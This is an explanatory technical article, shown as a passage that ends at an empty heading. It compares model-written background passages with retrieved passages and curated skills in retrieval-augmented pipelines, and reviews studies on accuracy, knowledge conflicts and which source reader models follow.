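# Self-generated and retrieved context in language-model pipelines, and when curated examples are more reliable

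## What is self-generated context, and where does it enter a retrieval pipeline?

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights, the numbers learned in training, without looking anything up. This knowledge stops at the date of the training text and is sparser on obscure subjects. Many systems therefore give the model extra text before it answers, such as a passage from a company's files, a worked example, or a page of instructions. The question and the extra text together form the prompt. When a search program fetches the extra text from a collection, the method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

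Self-generated context is text that a model writes and that it, or another model, then uses as input for a task. It usually replaces something the system would otherwise have retrieved, so this section explains retrieval first.

### From question to answer

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of commercial legal research tools, describes RAG as turning a closed-book setting into an open-book one. Without retrieval, a model asked for the year of an obscure court case may give a realistic but wrong year. With retrieval, the system first finds the case in a database and gives the model the record along with the question.

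A retrieval pipeline first cuts its documents into passages, or chunks, before anyone asks a question. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline like those used in industry and catalogued its errors by stage in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Chunking alone caused several of them. For example, one question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The search missed the chunk with the answer because it mentioned only "the country", and the name was in the previous chunk.

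When a question arrives, the retriever scores the chunks against it. The older way is to match words. BM25, the standard formula, gives a chunk the following amount for each question word it contains, and adds the amounts up:

IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L/A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, L is the chunk's length, A is the average chunk length in the collection, and IDF is a weight that is larger for words that are rarer across the collection. Engineers choose k and b, often about 1.2 and 0.75. With those values, in a chunk of average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1, two by 1.375 and ten by about 1.96, and the multiplier always stays below 2.2. Rare words affect the score most, which helps with names and part numbers. But the formula only counts exact matches, so a chunk that uses the word "lorries" scores nothing for the word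 "trucks" in a question.

Embeddings deal with this by representing each text as a long list of numbers, which a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the classic arrangement described in *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), questions and documents share one embedding space, and the retriever takes the k documents nearest to the question. The nearest documents may still be irrelevant. Magesh and colleagues asked a legal tool about notable opinions by a Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It returned a real case, Luther v. Locke, probably because the word "judge" and a plaintiff named Luther put the case close to the question. Many current systems combine word matching with embeddings, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). Leung and colleagues' pipeline adds a second model that reranks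 the candidates before the best ones go forward.

The system then joins the remaining chunks to the question, usually in front of it. The reader, the language model that answers from these chunks, receives the combined text as one sequence of tokens and continues it. Unless the system labels each part with its source, a passage from a statute and a passage that a model just made up arrive in the same form.

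### Why an example in the prompt changes the answer

Prompts often also contain exemplars, which are worked problems with solutions for the model to imitate. Models can learn a task from exemplars without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) illustrates this with a list of sentences that have nonsense labels. A complaint about cold soup is labeled "bar", and a sentence about a gorgeous evening with old friends is labeled "foo". The last sentence, about a place the writer would not go back to, has no label, and the model supplies "bar".

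In three models of three to four billion parameters, this happens through two groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence (complaint or praise) onto the label that follows it, so each label position holds both a class and a label. At the unlabelled sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers find the positions whose class matches and copy their labels. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reversed the answer. In a prompt with six exemplars, replacing one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, while keeping its label, reduced the odds of the right label against the wrong one by a factor of about eighteen. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class hardly changed the odds.

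This lookup never checks a label against anything outside the prompt, so it treats wrong exemplars the same as right ones. Gao and Gao studied only sentence labelling, and they found that when the labels are ordinary words, part of the model's preference comes from the words' meaning through a separate mechanism. That may explain why Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels barely hurt performance. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) starts from that result and reports that when every exemplar carried the same label, accuracy fell to 12% or less in models of up to eight billion parameters. Exemplars evidently convey what an answer may look like as well as which answer goes with which problem. The theory in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) is consistent with this. In that theory, exemplars work by identifying the task, and the influence of the written instruction vanishes as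 consistent exemplars accumulate. Inconsistent exemplars or formats prevent the model from identifying the task.

### Four places where the model can supply the text

The most direct substitution is to replace the retrieved passage with one the model writes. In *Generate Rather than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) skipped the search and prompted a model to "Generate a background document to answer the given question". They then gave the model that document along with the question, a method they call generate-then-read. The prompt has the same structure as in RAG, and only the source of the passage changes.

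The model can also generate text one step earlier, for use in retrieval. A question and the passage that answers it may share few words, and their embeddings may not be close. Methods such as HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings) therefore have the model write a hypothetical answer passage, then search for real passages that resemble it. The hypothetical passage does not have to be given to the reader model.

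Exemplars can also come from the model. Yu and colleagues wanted several different background passages for each question, but repeated sampling kept producing near-duplicates. So they had the model write a passage for every training question, clustered the question-and-passage pairs by their embeddings, and showed the model five pairs from one cluster at a time as examples. The method needed no human annotation.

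Last, self-generated context can enter the pipeline by being stored for later use. This matters most for agents, which are models that work through a task in steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Mishra and colleagues describe memories that store an agent's past experiences as embeddings and retrieve them with the same kind of search used for other documents. An agent can also write itself a skill, a reusable package of instructions for a class of tasks. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a test for when to stop, and an interface through which the agent calls it. It distinguishes skills, which encode how to act, from memories, which record what happened. Once either is stored in a collection, the retriever can fetch text that a model wrote, so the same context can be both retrieved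 and self-generated.

A model that explains a passage to itself can only spell out what its weights already hold, and the same limit applies to most self-generated context. In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026) inserted explanations into medical exam questions and varied who wrote them. Explanations by the model under test raised accuracy for five of seven models, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. Explanations by a larger model raised it for six, by 2.0 to 9.3 points. Even the largest gain failed their test for consistent movement towards the right answer, because the insertions also turned more correct answers into wrong ones than random shifts of the same size would have. Inserting blank space as long as a sentence lowered one Llama model's accuracy from 53.6% to 46.3%, so an insertion can do harm even without content. Memories are a partial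 exception, because an agent's note about a failed test run records information from outside the model.

### False, ill-fitting and vague text

Suppose a technician in Leeds asks an assistant how much cleaning concentrate to add to a full 10-gallon tank. The label prescribes 20 millilitres per litre and the gallons are imperial, so the answer is 909 millilitres. The model first generates a note for its own use.

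- Suppose the note gives the label's dose as 50 millilitres per litre. That is false.
- Suppose it gives 10 gallons as 37.9 litres and the dose as 757 millilitres. Both figures are right for US gallons, and the solution comes out a sixth too weak.
- Suppose it recommends following the manufacturer's instructions and measuring carefully. Nobody could object to that, and it leaves the technician where they started.

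Anyone who reads the label will catch the wrong dose. The problem with the gallon note is harder to catch. The conversion is correct and any reference book will confirm it, so someone has to compare the note with the task.

Law has many examples of this problem. One legal tool in Magesh and colleagues' study answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard and linked to a real case that was still good law. But that case described Planned Parenthood v. Casey, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Magesh and colleagues think such errors are potentially more dangerous than made-up cases because they are harder to spot. In software, the problem arises when libraries change between versions. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries that postdate the training of the eleven older models they tested, including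 CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini. They put a description of each change in the prompt. Of the outputs that still failed to adopt the change, 16.4% followed the old usage. Much of that code would presumably have worked with the previous version of the library.

Correct exemplars can reduce accuracy in the same way. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguish correct exemplars from useful ones. An exemplar is correct if it gives the right answer to its problem, and useful if removing it from the prompt would raise the expected error. For example, "I can't say this film is wonderful", labelled "negative", is correct. Yet as they replaced more of a prompt's 32 exemplars with correctly labelled sentences that had this kind of twisted wording, the model's accuracy on ordinary film-review sentences fell, in some cases below its accuracy with no exemplars. They attribute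 the drop to the model treating the exemplars as evidence of what sort of input to expect, which is misleading in this case.

It can be hard to tell whether text is false or just doesn't fit the task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of skills for agents, reports a self-written skill which stated that a 3D scan's coordinates were in millimetres. The agent's answer for the object's mass was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Ten days later, a patch made the test accept the millimetre reading too.

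A good skill contains specific instructions rather than vague advice. One of Li and colleagues' expert-written skills, for finding flood-risk stations in river data, names the statistical distribution that US government hydrologists use and includes the exact function calls to fit it. Advice to "apply a suitable statistical method" would also be correct for this task, but it wouldn't identify the distribution or explain how to fit it.

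### What "curated" means

A curated library is a collection whose items people or tests have selected and checked before use. The checks must cover whether an item is true, where it came from and what class of tasks it suits. Li and colleagues' benchmark illustrates how much work this can take. Contributors submitted 400 tasks with accompanying skills, which had to come from public repositories or earlier professional experience, contain no errors and carry over to similar tasks. Automatic checks ran a reference solution and rejected skills that gave away the answer to the particular task. A human reviewer then spent at least half an hour on each remaining submission, and 87 of the original 400 passed.

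Fit is the easiest part to skip. Jiang and colleagues' definition includes it as a separate component, the condition for when a skill applies. The note about the tank would have done no harm if it had been labeled "US gallons only" and the system had enforced that condition. Jiang and colleagues argue that a skill verified in several contexts is more reliable than a plan made up on the spot, for the same reason that a tested library function is more reliable than new code. The analogy is reasonable as long as the skill was tested in contexts similar to the current one.

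Retrieved text has not necessarily been vetted. Li and colleagues counted about two million publicly available skills and scored their quality on a 12-point scale that includes a mark for actionable guidance. The average was 6.2, compared with 10.1 for the skills in their benchmark. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a large marketplace and stole login details and cryptocurrency wallets. A retriever that ranks by similarity cannot reliably filter out such items, because a malicious or outdated item can closely match the question. Performance can also suffer when good items are available. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) describes tests under increasingly realistic conditions, up to a search through 34,000 skills. Performance dropped substantially, even across the settings that still supplied the curated skills.

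Vetting also reduces coverage. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested several tools, including Ask Practical Law AI, which drew only on articles by a publisher's own attorney-editors. It refused to answer, or answered without citing support, on 62% of questions, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI, which searched a far wider body of law. Both gave false or misleading answers more than one time in six. Those products have since changed, but any checked collection will have gaps, and a model can always write something to fill them. When is the checked collection the safer source?

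## Do answers improve when the model writes its own background passage?

Answers often improve when the model writes its own background passage, as long as it learned the relevant facts in training. The best-known evidence comes from Yu and colleagues' 2022 tests of generate-then-read, or GenRead. In the simplest version, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, writes the passage and then answers from it, with no worked examples and no outside text.

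Other groups tried similar methods around the same time. In generated-knowledge prompting, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 write facts relevant to commonsense questions, then added those facts to the input. In recitation, Sun and colleagues had a model recite relevant passages from memory before answering.

### Early comparisons with retrieval

Yu and colleagues used three sets of questions: Natural Questions (real Google queries), TriviaQA (from quiz websites) and WebQuestions (from Google's search suggestions). They scored answers by exact match, which accepts an answer only if it matches one on a list of correct answers, ignoring small differences in formatting.

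| Passage given to InstructGPT | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 57.5% | 18.6% |
| Written by InstructGPT | 28.0% | 59.0% | 24.6% |
| From Wikipedia, found with BM25 | 19.7% | 52.2% | 15.8% |
| From Wikipedia, found with DPR | 29.1% | 53.8% | 20.2% |
| From a Google search | 28.8% | 58.8% | 20.4% |

"Generate rather than Retrieve" reports an average gain of 6.9 points over using no passage, but the scores in its main table give an average gain of 4.9. The gain was only 1.5 points on TriviaQA, where the model already did well. Self-written passages were level with or ahead of retrieved ones on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, and about a point behind the best on Natural Questions. Some of the retrievers were weak, however, and passages found with BM25 led to worse results than no passage on all three datasets. DPR, which uses embeddings, had the advantage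 of being trained on these same datasets. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, Google search beat the self-written passage by 2.5 points.

A retriever can easily return ten passages or a hundred. GenRead gets different passages from a model by dividing the training questions into as many clusters as it needs passages, then prompting the model with examples from a different cluster each time.

A three-billion-parameter reader, trained on each dataset, then answered from ten passages at a time. With clustered passages it scored 71.6% on TriviaQA and 54.4% on WebQuestions, compared with 66.3% and 50.8% with DPR's passages from Wikipedia. On Natural Questions it scored lower with clustered passages (45.6%) than with DPR's (50.1%). The clustering method scored 2.2 points higher on average than plain repeated sampling. But examples drawn at random from the whole training set did nearly as well as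 those drawn from clusters, so the clusters themselves account for only about one point of that gain.

The clusters also did not make the self-written passages as varied as the results of a search. On Natural Questions, the first self-written passage contained a correct answer 48.0% of the time, against 44.6% for DPR's first passage. With twenty passages each, at least one contained a correct answer 74.5% of the time for the self-written set and 79.5% for DPR. Yu and colleagues estimate that writing ten passages takes about 3,000 times as much computation as retrieving them. DPR must first process all of Wikipedia, but after roughly 2,500 questions it has used less computation in total.

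In *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering*, Su, Patwary and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with a 530-billion-parameter model and ten worked examples in the prompt. Adding one self-written passage raised scores by 6.5 points on Natural Questions, 1.0 on TriviaQA and 4.7 on WebQuestions. GenRead had similar gains on the same datasets with a different model, which makes the effect more believable. One retrieved passage did better than one self-written passage by 1.2 to 1.8 points. The retriever could choose only from passages attached to training questions, so searching all of Wikipedia might have widened the gap.

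They then had the model write eight passages, answer from each one separately, and return the most common answer. This added more than 12 points on every set and brought TriviaQA to 68.6%, level with the retrieval systems of the time. Voting would probably also help a model that answers several times without any passage, so the gain is probably not all due to the passages.

### How a passage with no new facts can help

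The model computes its passage from the weights and the question, plus some random numbers if it samples, and random numbers carry no facts. The passage therefore can't contain information about the world that isn't already in the weights or the question. In the notation of information theory, let W be the fact in question, q the question, θ the weights and d the passage. Then

I(W; d | q, θ) = 0

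Anyone who could make full use of the model's weights and the question would learn nothing more about W from a passage the model wrote. A retrieved passage can add information because its author got the facts from somewhere else. A passage by a larger model can also add information, but only what that model's own weights contain. In Su and colleagues' tests, a small reader of 357 million parameters scored 28.5% on TriviaQA with its own passages, 32.2% with a retrieved passage, and 36.3% with passages by the 530-billion-parameter model.

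But a model that answers directly does not make full use of its weights. Yu and colleagues describe their method with the sum

p(a | q) = Σ p(a | d, q) × p(d | q)

The probability of an answer a is the sum, over every possible passage d, of the probability of a given d times the probability that the model writes d. For a perfectly consistent model, this sum would equal the probability that the model gives a when asked directly, so writing passages would not improve its answers. The gains in the table mean that real models are not consistent in this way. GenRead's simple version approximates the sum with a single likely passage, and Su and colleagues' vote over eight passages is a closer approximation.

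Yu and colleagues suggest that a direct answer can miss something the weights contain because the model was trained to continue ordinary text, which is more like writing a document than giving a bare answer.

Reasoning models write intermediate text, called thinking, before they answer, so they supply themselves with context by default. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of models including Gemini 3 and GPT-5, reports that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not state directly. For facts they had not encoded, the figure was only 5% to 15%, and some of those answers may have been good guesses. Each question was about a single fact, so answering it did not require step-by-step reasoning.

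Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that thinking helped the model answer simple factual questions that it otherwise almost never got right. One mechanism they identify is "generative self-retrieval", in which the model writes down facts that help it recall the one it needs. But when the model made up a fact along the way, its final answer was more likely to be false. Choosing lines of reasoning without false statements improved accuracy.

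Models don't necessarily write good background passages without help. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four reasoning models with and without an added instruction to think step by step. The models don't need the instruction for mathematics and coding, but they recalled facts better with it. Further training with rewards for correct answers also improved their recall.

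In the 2026 experiments with inserted explanations, by a different Yu and colleagues, results were less favourable for models that do no such thinking. Across three datasets, self-written explanations moved the model towards the right answer more consistently than chance in 6 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 4 for blank space. However, the model wrote each explanation without seeing the question, so, unlike GenRead, it could not target the fact needed to answer the question.

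None of these 2026 studies compares a self-written passage with a retrieved one. Direct comparisons with current models are scarce, and the 2022 scores are best treated as historical results rather than a guide to how current models perform.

### True passages and useful passages

A passage can contain errors and still lead to the right answer. In *Beyond Factuality*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) scored passages separately for factuality and usefulness on 500 items from Natural Questions. A program measured factuality by comparing the sentences of each passage with outside evidence, mainly from Wikipedia. The researchers measured usefulness by checking the answers that a reader gave from the passage.

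| Source of the passage | Factuality score | Contradicted by evidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved with DPR | 97.8% | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| LLaMA | 94.2% | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| ChatGPT | 83.6% | 2.8% | 43.4% |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.4% | 13.8% | 32.5% |

DPR's passages were almost entirely factual, as expected, since they come from Wikipedia. ChatGPT's passages were less factual but produced more correct answers. Most of their shortfall in factuality came from statements that the program could neither confirm nor refute. The evidence contradicted FLAN-T5's passages far more often, and FLAN-T5 did worse than retrieval.

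When asked who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", LLaMA produced a passage that misstated who had recorded it but named the right songwriter, Billy Hill, and the reader model answered correctly. FLAN-T5's passage credited Irving Berlin, and the reader model repeated the mistake. For a question about acidic rain and snow, DPR retrieved an accurate passage about ice pellets, and the reader model wrongly answered "icy rain". Across the Natural Questions sample, correct answers correlated weakly with the passage's factuality when a model wrote it, and weakly with its relevance when DPR retrieved it.

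A model can more easily produce a relevant passage when it writes one for the question. Asked which city Zeus was the patron god of, DPR retrieved a passage about a festival at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia, while InstructGPT wrote that Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia. Yu and colleagues cite this as an example of generated passages being much easier to read. The generated passage is also less accurate, because Olympia was a sanctuary, not a city. The benchmark scores only the answer, but the error could mislead someone who reads the passage.

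Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA made more errors in longer passages and on less popular topics. *Evaluating Self-Generated Documents for Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) adapts GenRead's clustering, using real Wikipedia passages as the examples. According to the 2026 study of inserted explanations, its results show that the benefit depends on the document's format and on the dataset.

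In *To Generate or to Retrieve?* (2024), Frisoni, Cocchieri and colleagues reported large gains from generated passages in medicine. Their generator, PMC-LLaMA, wrote five passages for each exam question, three of them after seeing the answer options. The researchers removed any phrase in which it guessed the answer. These passages raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2, a general model with seven billion parameters, from 36.9% to 52.6% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Passages retrieved from medical Wikipedia articles raised it only to 37.2%.

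This is weak evidence for self-generated context, because the reader did not write the passages. PMC-LLaMA wrote them, and it had trained on 4.8 million papers, 30,000 medical books and MedQA's training questions, so the passages contained medical knowledge that LLaMA-2 lacked. LLaMA-3, a newer reader that already did well on medical questions, gained only 2.5 points on MedQA from the same passages. Over three exams it gained 0.7 on average, with a loss of 0.9 on one of them.

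### Rare, recent and private facts

If a fact is in neither the model's weights nor the question, writing more passages can only produce more guesses. Rare facts are the best-studied case. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works of widely varying popularity. They turned facts from the database Wikidata into questions such as "Who was the director of [film]?" and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views.

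GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly without help. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, the strongest version of GPT-3 got 19% right. Model size made little difference on these questions, with a 6-billion-parameter model scoring 15% and a 20-billion-parameter model scoring 16%. Larger models did better on popular subjects. Even the low scores may overstate what the models know, because some answers are easy to guess. For example, a person's name often reveals their nationality.

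Mallen and colleagues also tried GenRead on PopQA. It did little or nothing for small models. It helped GPT-3 considerably overall, but accuracy on unpopular subjects stayed low. Retrieval worked much better on those subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a 2.7-billion-parameter model given a retrieved passage beat GPT-3 without one.

Current models may do better on some obscure facts than GPT-3 did. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest, so part of what looked like missing knowledge may have been a failure to recall it. Thinking can't recover facts the model never encoded, such as a drug interaction discovered after training or a hospital's internal dosing rule. The model needs those facts in the prompt.

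When the model lacks a fact, it may invent a plausible one. When asked who died in the first episode of *Stranger Things*, InstructGPT wrote a passage in which a monster killed Will Byers, and then answered "Will Byers". The right answer was Benny Hammond. In a sample of 100 Natural Questions items, Yu and colleagues attributed eight wrong answers to such invented passages.

Retrieved passages can also be out of date. Some reference answers in Natural Questions date from 2018, as does the Wikipedia snapshot behind them. The reference answer for the most-followed person on Instagram was Selena Gomez, but GenRead answered Cristiano Ronaldo, who had since overtaken her. Here the model's training text was newer than the collection. But an operator can update a collection by adding a document, whereas Yu and colleagues expect that the model would need some retraining to learn new knowledge.

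### Combining the two

Since self-written and retrieved passages fail on different questions, a system can use both. Yu and colleagues combined self-written passages with DPR's and scored 5.7 points higher on average than with DPR's alone, and 4.4 higher than with the self-written ones alone.

*Generator-Retriever-Generator Approach for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Abdallah and Jatowt, 2024) combines generated passages with retrieved documents. InstructGPT writes 10 to 50 passages for each question, and an embedding model keeps up to five that are most similar to the question. A retriever also searches a separate collection of documents. A seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, trained for the task, then answers using both sets of passages. The system scored 76.8% on TriviaQA, 58.5% on Natural Questions and 56.0% on WebQuestions.

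On Natural Questions, the same reader scored 44.5% with generated passages alone and 42.6% with DPR passages alone. The hybrid scored 14 points higher than either, but it also used a stronger retriever, EMDR, which had already reached 52.5% with its own, much smaller reader. Combining the sources therefore explains at most part of the 14-point difference.

The alternative is to choose a source for each question. Mallen and colleagues did this with a popularity threshold for each type of question. GPT-3 received a retrieved passage for questions below the threshold and wrote its own for those above it. This scored 46.5% on PopQA, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. Choosing helped because retrieval sometimes introduced errors. On 10% of the questions, GPT-3 answered correctly without a retrieved passage but incorrectly with one. Only 14% of those passages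 contained the correct answer.

Page views are a convenient guide to which source to use when every question names one subject with a Wikipedia page, but most real questions don't. The type of question also matters, not just the subject's popularity. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) finds that retrieval helps with factual questions but adds little on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that already contain everything needed to solve them. For these problems, the search mostly returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. A hybrid that gives the reader model both generated and retrieved passages removes the need to choose a source in advance, but the model must then resolve any conflicts between them.

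## Which does a model follow when its own knowledge and a retrieved passage disagree?

A model usually follows the text in its prompt, even when it would have answered correctly without that text. When the prompt contains a retrieved passage and a conflicting passage written by a model, models have tended to follow the model-written one. Most of the detailed experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so their percentages are out of date. Tests from 2026 measure somewhat different things but show related problems.

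### A generated passage against a retrieved one

Hybrid systems give the reader model both retrieved and generated passages. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, studied what happens when the two conflict. One question was "what is bermuda competing in the winter olympics?" The retrieved passage mentioned one athlete, a cross-country skier, while the generated passage described Bermuda's athletes competing in skeleton, a sledding sport. The reader answered "cross-country skiing" when given only the retrieved passage, and "skeleton" when given either the generated passage alone or both passages.

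To find more cases like this, they worked through about 32,500 questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA:

1. They retrieved the best-matching Wikipedia passage for each question and had a model write another of about the same length, as in GenRead.
2. The reader answered the question twice, once from each passage.
3. They kept the question only if each answer appeared word for word in its passage and exactly one of the two answers was correct.
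4. The reader answered again with both passages, in random order. By comparing this answer with the two earlier ones, the researchers could tell which passage it had followed.

About a fifth of the questions passed the third step. The table covers those where the retrieved passage had the right answer. The same model wrote the generated passage and read both.

| Model | Natural Questions: followed the wrong generated passage | Natural Questions: followed the correct retrieved passage | TriviaQA: followed the wrong generated passage | TriviaQA: followed the correct retrieved passage |
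|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 17.4% | 76.5% | 17.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.8% | 14.7% | 73.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 72.2% | 18.1% | 72.1% | 19.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 20.7% | 65.6% | 21.0% |

The remaining answers matched neither passage. When the generated passage was the correct one, GPT-4 followed it more than 90% of the time on both datasets.

GPT-4's cases in the table make up only about 6% of the Natural Questions set, so these figures are not error rates for hybrid systems as a whole. GPT-4's preference for its own passage was also reasonable, because that passage was the correct one in 59.5% of its conflicts on Natural Questions and 71.5% on TriviaQA. Always following the generated passage would have produced those same scores. GPT-4 scored about 61.5% and 73.1% when given both passages, so it gained very little from comparing them.

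### Why the generated passage wins

A model might follow a passage it generated simply because the passage agrees with its memory. Tan and colleagues tested this by asking each question without a passage and keeping only the questions where this unaided answer differed from the answers in both the generated and retrieved passages. On the remaining Natural Questions items, GPT-3.5 still followed the wrong generated passage 68% of the time and the correct retrieved one 13% of the time. It gave its unaided answer less than 1% of the time. GPT-4's preference for generated passages weakened a little under this test, but agreement with memory cannot be the main cause of the preference.

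Similarity to the question has more support. One question asked which city was Pakistan's capital between 1959 and 1967, while Islamabad was under construction. The generated passage began "Between 1959 and 1967, the capital of Pakistan was Karachi". The retrieved passage had the right answer, but in a remark that the capital "was first shifted temporarily to Rawalpindi in the early 60s". GPT-3.5 answered "Karachi". On the TriviaQA conflicts where the generated passage was wrong, its word overlap with the question was still about twice that of the retrieved passage (0.37 against 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1).

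The evidence that similarity drives the choice is correlational. The researchers sorted the questions into five equal groups by how much more the generated passage resembled the question than the retrieved one did. Models generally preferred the generated passage more strongly when this gap was larger. The researchers also tried to get models to write passages that answered the question without resembling it, which would have allowed a proper experiment, but found this hard.

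Completeness was easier to vary. The retrieved passages were slices of about 100 words from longer articles, so many started or stopped mid-thought, while the generated ones were short but complete. The researchers had models write longer passages, then cut them to the same length, either at the end of a sentence or wherever the limit fell. They compared only questions where all the versions were about equally similar to the question. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 followed complete generated passages seven times as often as retrieved ones. The ratio was 2.9 for passages cut at the end of a sentence and 2.8 for those cut anywhere. For Llama 2 13B, the ratios were 4.1, 1.7 and 1.6. Losing the end of a passage evidently matters much more than stopping mid-sentence. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's ratio fell less, from 4.5 to 3.8 for passages cut at the end of a sentence.

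Splitting vetted documents into fixed lengths therefore puts them at a disadvantage against newly generated text. This explains only part of the preference, since the readers still preferred generated passages that had been split the same way.

The preference extended to other models' writing. GPT-4 followed its own wrong passages 4.2 times as often as the correct retrieved ones. With passages by GPT-3.5 the ratio was 3.3, and with passages by Llama 2 13B it was 1.7. Using a different retriever, or passages picked by human annotators, made little difference in the one model tested this way.

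### When only the author and the answer change

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They took 1,000 human-written passages each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a set of real search queries, and had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase them. They also had the models invent a wrong answer to each question, and swapped it into copies of the passages. When a model was given a true human passage and a false passage of its own, it based its answer on the true one 67% to 81% of the time.

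Two differences in design probably account for most of this. A paraphrase has the same content as the original, so it is about as complete and as close to the question, whereas in Tan and colleagues' study the model wrote its passage specifically to answer the question. Chen and colleagues also planted their false answers, which a model can often spot if it knows the subject, while the false answers in the other study were the model's own mistakes. On questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong five times out of five without help, it chose true passages over false ones only about 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

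One follow-up test by Chen and colleagues supports this reading. They had models write new passages from each question and its correct answer, instead of paraphrasing. GPT-3.5 preferred these passages to the human ones 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. Llama 2 showed no such preference (38% and 57%), so the effect may depend on the model. The sample was also small, at only 100 passages.

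Their finding of no bias also holds better when a model reads passages to answer a question than when it ranks them. When asked to rate from 1 to 5 how well passages would answer a question, Llama 2 gave its own false passages an average of 3.31 on Natural Questions and true human-written ones 2.90. A system that used Llama 2 to rerank search results could therefore lose the true passage before it reached the model that answers the question.

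*On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar result with versions of the same retrieved document rewritten by language models and by other methods. Once the versions were equally likely to retain the answer, accuracy did not depend on whether a model had produced them. Reader models seem to favour text that addresses the question directly, rather than machine-written text as such. A model asked to write a passage for a question produces such direct text whether or not its facts are right.

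### A right answer from memory against a wrong document

The studies so far used two competing passages. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested a single document against the model's memory. They collected more than 1,200 questions on drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answer in the document, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with similar, invented or comical ones. Each model answered first without the document and then with it.

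| Model | Dropped a correct answer for a wrong document | Dropped a wrong answer for a correct document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |

Claude Opus accepted correct documents as often as GPT-4o did but accepted wrong ones only half as often, so a model can reject more wrong documents without also rejecting more correct ones.

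Models were less likely to accept an answer that was far from their own. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to 45 mg when the document gave that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. This is useful protection against typing errors and jokes, but not against mistakes that a human editor would also miss.

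Models were also less likely to follow a document when they were more confident in their own answer. For every additional 10 percentage points of probability a model assigned to its own answer, its chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. GPT-4 followed documents less when invited to use its judgment than when told to stick strictly to the text. Adding four more related documents cut the rate at which GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer from 58% to 38%, but it also reduced Claude Opus's accuracy when using a correct document from 94% to 84%.

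Wu and colleagues tried a simple correction. They had the model answer with and without the document, adjusted the answers' probabilities because a document nearly always raises them, and kept the answer with the higher adjusted probability. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, although it also ignored correct documents more often. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers.

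Older studies of such conflicts gave very different figures. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites work by Longpre and colleagues, in which models kept 47% of their own answers after a simple swap of names in the passage, and work by Xie and colleagues, in which models followed a fluent false passage 96% of the time. It attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, which fits the olanzapine example. General progress in capability had evidently not removed the problem by the time of GPT-5.2, a more recent model. The paper cites a result in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that call for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible contradiction.

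### Users and long prompts

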